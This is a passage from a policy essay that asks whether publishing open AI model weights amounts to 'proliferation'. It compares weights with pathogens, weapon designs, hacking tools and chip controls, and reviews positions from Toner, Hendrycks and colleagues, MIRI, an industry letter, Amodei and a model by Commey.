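Controls on AI models are also harder to maintain because the models age. Plutonium has the same properties it had in 1968, but a rule that covers models above a certain size or test score needs regular revision. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrast this with the nuclear regime, which governments did not have to rebuild every few years. The contrast is reasonable, although the lists of nuclear equipment under export control also need updating.

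### Pathogens, weapon designs and hacking tools

People commonly speak of the proliferation of pathogens, weapon designs and hacking tools. These differ from warheads, and each resembles model weights in some ways.

Pathogens multiply, so laboratories that hold them have an accounting problem much like the one with weights. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that a thief needs only a tiny amount from one vial to grow large volumes within hours or a day. Because such a theft leaves the number of vials unchanged, the committee concluded that counting them gives a false sense of security. It recommended recording which agents a laboratory holds, where they are, who has access to them and when. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, inspectors may still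 have containers opened for a vial-by-vial count, which would reveal a missing vial but could not detect the removal of a small amount from one.

A developer can protect closed weights as the National Research Council recommends for pathogens, by limiting and recording who can access the file. Open release ends this protection by giving everyone access.

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the transfer of pathogens for hostile purposes, even though pathogens multiply and inspectors cannot count them reliably. A treaty can therefore ban the spread of something that people can copy. This makes the convention the best answer to the objection that model weights cannot proliferate because the original stays in place and nobody can count the copies.

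Pathogens are unlike weights in other ways. A laboratory can destroy its stock with heat, and growing a culture takes some skill. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, so guarding laboratories cannot close off every source. A new model has only one source at first, its developer, so a government that acted before release could in principle stop it from spreading.

Weapon designs, like model weights, are information. In late 2001 or early 2002, the Khan network sent Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya's former programme, notes that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". The agency found it particularly disturbing that the electronic information included weapon design. The Jerusalem Post wrote that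 electronic files could reach a potentially unlimited number of customers.

Libya had a weapon design but was still far from a bomb. The IAEA concluded that the country could not design or make weapon components, and found no sign that it had tried to develop a weapon. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the parts it received for them included no rotating ones. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that the electronic files could make it hard for inspectors to stop nuclear proliferation, so it treated the spread of information as something that leads to proliferation.

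Someone who downloads a general model hoping to build a nuclear or biological weapon is in a position similar to Libya's, with advice but without the material or equipment. A model is more useful than a folder of drawings in that it can answer follow-up questions and adapt a plan to the equipment at hand. But it may be less reliable, because its answers, unlike a tested design, may not work.

EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool, exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Experts widely attribute it to the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and by the end of June attackers had used it in two destructive outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. The tool's original owner still had its copy, nobody could recall the others,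 and attackers could reuse the tool without rediscovering the flaw. Similarly, a developer that releases model weights keeps its own copy, nobody can recall the others, and people can use the model without having to train it themselves.

Unlike a model, EternalBlue had a specific remedy. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the tool became public, and the attacks did so much damage partly because many organisations had not installed it. A patch closes the one hole that such a tool exploits, while a capable model can be used to look for others. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders coped with earlier worms through better software and patching, without restricting access to computers. That history is encouraging about hacking but less relevant to biology, where no software update protects people from a new virus.

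| What spreads | Does the giver keep the original? | What does the new holder still need to do serious harm? | What can limit the harm afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | No | A way to deliver and detonate it | Return or seizure |
| Pathogen | Yes, if the giver keeps a culture | Equipment, skill and a way to spread it | Vaccines, treatment, destruction of known stocks |
| Weapon design | Yes | Material, a workshop and specialists | Controls on the material |
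| Hacking tool | Yes | A vulnerable target | A patch for the flaw |
| Open weights | Yes | Hardware to run the model, plus a vulnerable target or the means to make a weapon | Patches for hacking; controls on materials for weapons |

Hacking tools are the closest comparison to model weights overall. People can copy both exactly and run them without understanding them, and anyone who publishes either loses control of it for good. When the concern is nuclear or biological weapons, however, a weapon design is the better comparison, because the downloader still has to make the weapon.

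This weakens the legal claim. None of the three weapons treaties covers hacking tools as such, although the Wassenaar Arrangement has controlled some equipment and software for delivering them since 2013. The term "cyber proliferation" is therefore evidence of how people use the word "proliferation" rather than of what those treaties prohibit. If weights are like designs, the treaties would apply to a release mainly through their assistance clauses, which are a poor fit for a release to the general public.

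### Uranium and chips

The more practical objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI lacks a scarce physical ingredient. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI systems, by contrast, are well known. The AI Frontiers commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

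The usual reply is that advanced chips are the scarce input. Even Klyman and Piliero, who generally doubt the nuclear analogy, accept that large models and bombs both require finite physical inputs. They report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

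Critics answer that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. These are real weaknesses, but imperfect controls can still slow people down, and the weaknesses don't distinguish chips from nuclear technology as sharply as the critics suggest. The Khan network, for example, supplied Libya with centrifuge technology for years despite export controls.

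The bigger problem with applying the comparison to open weights is that the barrier limits training a model but not copying it. Every plutonium bomb needs about 8 kg of its own plutonium, so 100 bombs take about 800 kg, and a shortage limits the hundredth bomb as much as the first. A model needs a huge number of chips only once, for training, and the hundredth copy needs only a machine to run it on.

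Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, shows how large the difference is. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 8.1 × 10¹¹ for this one. Suppose someone has eight H100 processors, about the minimum for running it, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

- Training the model on these processors would take about 360 years.
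- Processing 100 million tokens, the amount in the UK AI Security Institute's cost estimate for a simulated cyberattack, would take about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is one part in 450,000 of the training, or about seven hours of work at the same rate, although in practice running a model is less efficient and would take longer.
- Serving a million people who each use 100,000 tokens a day would keep about 300 such groups of eight processors busy around the clock, and probably more.

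Chip controls can therefore do a good deal to stop a country from training a leading model. They can also limit large-scale use, such as an intelligence agency using a model to read millions of intercepted messages a day. They do very little to stop a small group from running a model if it has downloaded the weights and can buy or rent one suitable server. Klyman and Piliero similarly think that governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing a finished model from spreading is "next to impossible".

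A government could try to extend chip controls to possession by tracking every machine that can run a dangerous model. That would mean monitoring servers that many ordinary businesses own or rent for the largest models, and household computers for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. Few people have a legitimate reason to own plutonium, so no nuclear control interferes with ordinary life nearly as much.

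Open release also undermines chip controls. A country that cannot buy thousands of advanced processors can download a model trained on thousands of them. It skips training, the stage at which the controls work, much as a country given plutonium would not need a reactor to make it. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that if open models are good enough for most military and commercial purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile the restricted chips.

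A country that downloads a model's weights but lacks the chips to train such a model gains no ability to train its successor. If foreign developers stopped publishing weights, the country could adapt the ones it had, but it would struggle to keep up with newer models without more chips. A country that received 8 kg of plutonium and could not make more might still have enough for a bomb.

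## Wider definitions of proliferation and the case for using them

Most people who call open release "proliferation" are using one of several wider definitions rather than a treaty clause. Whether open release fits depends heavily on which definition they choose.

### Holders, latency and capability

The word "proliferation" comes from biology, where cells proliferate by dividing. This literal sense fits a weight file much better than a warhead, because people can copy a file endlessly but cannot make a second warhead by copying the first. But recipes and holiday photographs also proliferate in this sense, so applying the word to model weights does not show that anything dangerous has happened.

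Scholars of nuclear weapons have given "proliferation" narrower meanings, and critics in the field complain that many of these are of limited use or logically inconsistent. If proliferation is any growth in nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union were the worst proliferators of the Cold War. A researcher who adopts that definition but counts only states that get a first bomb isn't measuring proliferation as defined. Limiting the word to events after the NPT came into force in 1970 doesn't help much, because it would exclude China's first bomb in 1964 but include an identical one in 1971.

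Politics also affects whose actions are called proliferation. The United States imposed sanctions on India for its 1998 nuclear tests and later agreed to civil nuclear cooperation with it, although India kept its weapons. Politics may be affecting the treatment of open models too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan supports open-weight models. A year later, the administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026). Someone who calls only the Chinese releases proliferation is basing the label on rivalry with China rather than on the act of releasing weights.

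Under the simplest definition, proliferation occurs when more parties have something than before. Open release clearly meets this definition if the thing counted is the model, but not if it is a weapon. The definition therefore doesn't help resolve the main disagreement, which is over what to count. It also treats a hospital the same as a terrorist group. Treating all holders alike hardly matters for nuclear weapons, which nearly every state has promised not to acquire, but it matters for models because most new holders are harmless.

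If proliferation means growth in latency, the ability to produce a weapon, then releasing a model can count as proliferation even if the model is not itself a weapon. Political scientists estimate a country's nuclear latency from factors such as its uranium deposits, electricity supply and number of metallurgists and nuclear engineers. A model might do some of the engineers' work. Open release would then raise latency for people who have the materials and equipment but lack advice, and do little for everyone else.

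Engineering degrees and power stations also raise latency. Japan has reactors, plutonium and the engineers to build a bomb fairly quickly, yet it remains a party to the NPT in good standing. If growing latency counted as proliferation, NPT parties would often be promoting proliferation when they kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Latency is also not unique to open release. A biologist who subscribes to a capable closed model gains some too, though only until the developer closes the account. For hacking, there is little difference between latency and possession, because a model that can carry out an attack is already most of the weapon.

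AI policy writers usually use "proliferation" to mean the spread of dangerous capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe nonproliferation policies as those that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Their examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. By this definition, proliferation includes publishing a model that can guide a biologist through making a virus, or offering that model through a badly guarded interface, but not publishing a weak chatbot.

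| Definition of proliferation | Publishing an ordinary chatbot | Publishing a model as good as an expert virologist | Offering the virology model through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parties hold a weapon | No | No | No |
| More parties hold the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| More parties could produce a weapon | Hardly | Yes, if they mainly lacked advice | Yes, until the developer cuts them off |
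| Dangerous capability spreads | No | Yes, unless an equivalent is already public | Yes, if the safeguards fail |

The number of model holders is the only measure that clearly separates open release from access through an interface, and it does so by leaving out how dangerous the model is.

### Preventing release

The case for a wider definition starts from the fact that nobody can take back published weights. Some people would use a dangerous model to kill, and a government that wants to stop them has to act before the release.

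Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) develop this into a policy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies to guard the weights of the most capable models and screen out malicious users. The aim is to keep dangerous abilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Open release defeats the last two measures, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without being screened by the company.

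They write that a bioweapon "cookbook" becomes "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public, and they use the same phrase for weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. In their view, publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. They would therefore secure weights against well-funded terrorists but not against the best national spy agencies. Security against those agencies could take years to achieve and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

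The NPT forbids giving a warhead to any recipient, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would accept several "responsible states" having models that people could turn into weapons. They credit the NPT with uniting the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but its main articles concern warheads and states. Resolution 1540, which covers non-state actors, is a closer precedent.

For open weights, they propose an international ban on releasing models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. They say the idea draws on the Biological Weapons Convention. Yet in their own comparison of approaches, they use that convention as the example of low control and recommend medium control, represented by the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Such a ban would require testing models before release, and the biological convention has no organization that could do this.

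The argument is strong when a model is the first to reach a dangerous level of capability. If nobody outside the company has that capability yet, no remedy will be left by the time harm is proven. The argument is much weaker for the next model at the same level, since stopping its release would leave the first one online.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, would intervene earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b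 took about five times, so nobody could lawfully train a new model on that scale, let alone publish it. The measures under "nonproliferation and enforcement" in the paper's overview include export controls on AI chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions and visa bans.

The draft is meant to preserve access to current, safe AI. It would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 processors, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, which is enough to run the smaller published models. According to Commey, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. The proposal therefore resembles the NPT's ban on making bombs more than its ban on transferring them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

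### Buffers and resilience

Critics object partly to the word's associations. Nuclear nonproliferation involves secret designs, export licences and inspectors, so someone who calls publishing a model "proliferation" is already partly arguing for such measures before showing that the model is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that differences in vocabulary can hide assumptions. They describe nonproliferation as a mindset that centralises control as much as possible, giving it to governments or developers rather than users.

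People can use the word "proliferation" without supporting a policy of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor give the release of an open-weight model as an example of "a sudden proliferation of capabilities", and then argue against trying to prevent it. Helen Toner also writes of "proliferated models" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The disagreement is mostly about what governments should do.

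Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the control cannot last. She distinguishes between policies that target the best models of the moment and policies that target a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The best model costs more to train every year, so only a few large computing centres can produce one. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper, and Toner says that something that took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everybody with a large plot of land.

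Toner proposes instead that governments prepare during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in widely available ones. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines and help the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for new kinds of attack. She supports limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, and she has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, if pressed, want only a year or two of delay. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

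The weakness of the buffer strategy is that the buffer may be too short. The AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks leaves only a few months. A hospital with competent staff can patch its computers in that time, but no government can develop and distribute a new vaccine that quickly unless most of the work is already done. If the lag in biology is similar, the strategy requires either much earlier preparation or more delay than the moderate amount Toner accepts.

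Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about fragility. When many products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping capable models scarce for its safety loses that protection if the weights leak or training becomes cheap. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early-warning systems, research on how attackers actually use AI, protection for whistleblowers and more use of AI by defenders. They also favour open releases, but cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one were ever built.

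The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. It says a government needs better reasons for a measure that acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A ban on releasing weights would do at least the first two. The paper also asks advocates of such bans where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict access through interfaces or the movement of researchers.

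Their precedent is a US bill of 1995, whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar knowledge requirement is also the most plausible limit on the assistance clauses in the weapons treaties.

Kapoor and Narayanan raise the most serious difficulty themselves. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to resort to harsher and less effective measures. That is a good reason to start now, but a government would still have to decide what to do about a dangerous model that is ready for release before the defences are.

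### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

This argument became urgent in Washington in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at much lower cost. On 24 July, companies responded to talk of restrictions with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter eventually had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft.

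The signatories accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed suppliers would create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor share this last concern. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for products a company can repair or recall, but it is hard to reconcile with their admission that developers cannot control released weights, because the weights will already be out by the time someone demonstrates the harm.

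Security experts cited by CyberScoop answered that low-level criminals, who until now lacked the skill or money for serious attacks, are among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. Both claims may be true, since the same tool can help both a software company and a criminal. The letter includes no measurement of which effect is larger.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights spread access to AI and give customers more control. He saw little security benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation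 and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. This is also a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the defences that work against existing bioterrorism will work against the AI-assisted kind. They may be right about which defences work, but Amodei is concerned with how long those defences take to build.

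Anthropic's position is closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than the phrase "no ban" suggests. Mandatory testing achieves little unless a model that fails has to stay closed, at least until its developer fixes the problem. For that model, the test would amount to a ban on release. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei wants test results to decide each case, as do Özcan and colleagues, who propose several tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. Amodei concedes that testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, since it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker open competitors, and Nvidia and the cloud companies among the signatories gain when customers run models themselves.

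### A model of whom secrecy delays

Commey approaches the dispute mathematically by asking whom a developer delays when it keeps a model closed. The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as hostile state agencies, opportunists who attack only when it is easy, and defenders. If the developer withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders look for a substitute through theft, distillation, a foreign release or some other route. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is

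1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes and 1/λ is its average wait in years. An immediate release raises this chance to 1, so the capability it adds for the group, measured at time *t*, is

q × e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so without release they would wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years to get such a model. The share still waiting after one year, e^(−λt), would be 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release has therefore added more for defenders by that point. Opportunists, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly its full usefulness.

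Commey's main result is that restricting a model gives adversaries a head start over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey calls this spread through unequal routes "asymmetric proliferation". The term describes spread that happens while the developer withholds its model, which is almost the reverse of the usual claim that publication causes proliferation.

A head start for adversaries doesn't by itself make release the better policy. The model also counts the benefits of access, misuse by opportunists and a one-time cost for the fact that nobody can recall the weights. In a simplified version, open release becomes better than closed access once the adversaries' rate exceeds

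λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which gives later effects less weight and is 0.35 in the baseline. θ is the advantage that closed access would have if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the model from the start. If θ is 0.7, λ* is about 0.82, so release is better when adversaries would find a substitute within about 1.2 years on average. If θ is 0.9, release is better only when they would find one within about four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, closed access is always at least as good.

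Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders first and publishing it later, which is close to a formal version of Toner's buffer. The chance that a defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute, and before the public release, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' speed of deployment, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the baseline speed of 2.5 and a one-year head start, the chance is about 70%. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries fast (λ = 4), it is only 11%, and even an unlimited head start would hardly improve it. A buffer is therefore worth little to organisations that take years to install a fix.

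With the baseline values, the full model ranks a head start of 1.72 years first, closely followed by open weights with default safeguards. Closed access comes third and open weights with minimal restrictions last. Commey also ran the model with 2,048 other combinations of values. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Closed access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

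The values are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. Commey also assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that adversaries and defenders find theirs independently. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with recent events such as Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3's weights, which let every adversary and defender download the same substitute on the same day. Such releases shorten the head start that restriction gives adversaries, which weakens one of the arguments for publishing.

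The baseline also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, although few small defenders own the servers that Kimi K3 needs. When Commey adds delays, immediate release beats the head start only if defenders put the model to use sooner than adversaries do. The analyst must also supply a figure for the harm a catastrophe would cause, so anyone who fears a pandemic enough can enter one that makes closed access the better option.

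The model can't settle whether to publish, but it improves the definition based on capability. One can ask how much a release adds for each group, and by when, instead of asking whether it is proliferation. A state that already has an equivalent AI model gains almost nothing from the release, whereas an opportunist may gain nearly everything the released model can do.

### "Diffusion" and "irreversible release"

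Some writers avoid the nuclear association by speaking of diffusion, the economists' word for the gradual adoption of a technology. The signatories of the industry letter prefer this word, writing that America wins "by diffusing it into the workflows of factories, hospitals, farms" and other ordinary workplaces. "Diffusion" describes legitimate use well, because businesses have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. It fits misuse less well because, as Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The word is also about as loaded as "proliferation", though in the other direction, and it covers subscriptions to closed models as well as downloads of open ones.

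"Irreversible release" is a narrower term. It describes something a developer does and says that it can't be undone, which is the one feature of release that Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei and the signatories of the letter all accept. The term excludes ordinary access through an interface, and it doesn't imply that the model is a weapon. It also excludes theft, and that is reasonable if the question is what developers may publish, but not if the question is who has the model.

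The term "proliferation" applies to a harmless chatbot as much as to a model that designs nerve agents. Anyone who wants to restrict a release still has to show what the model can do and who could not already do it, but using the term makes that step easy to skip. A legislature could require tests before any irreversible release of a highly capable model without first deciding whether the model's weights are weapons.
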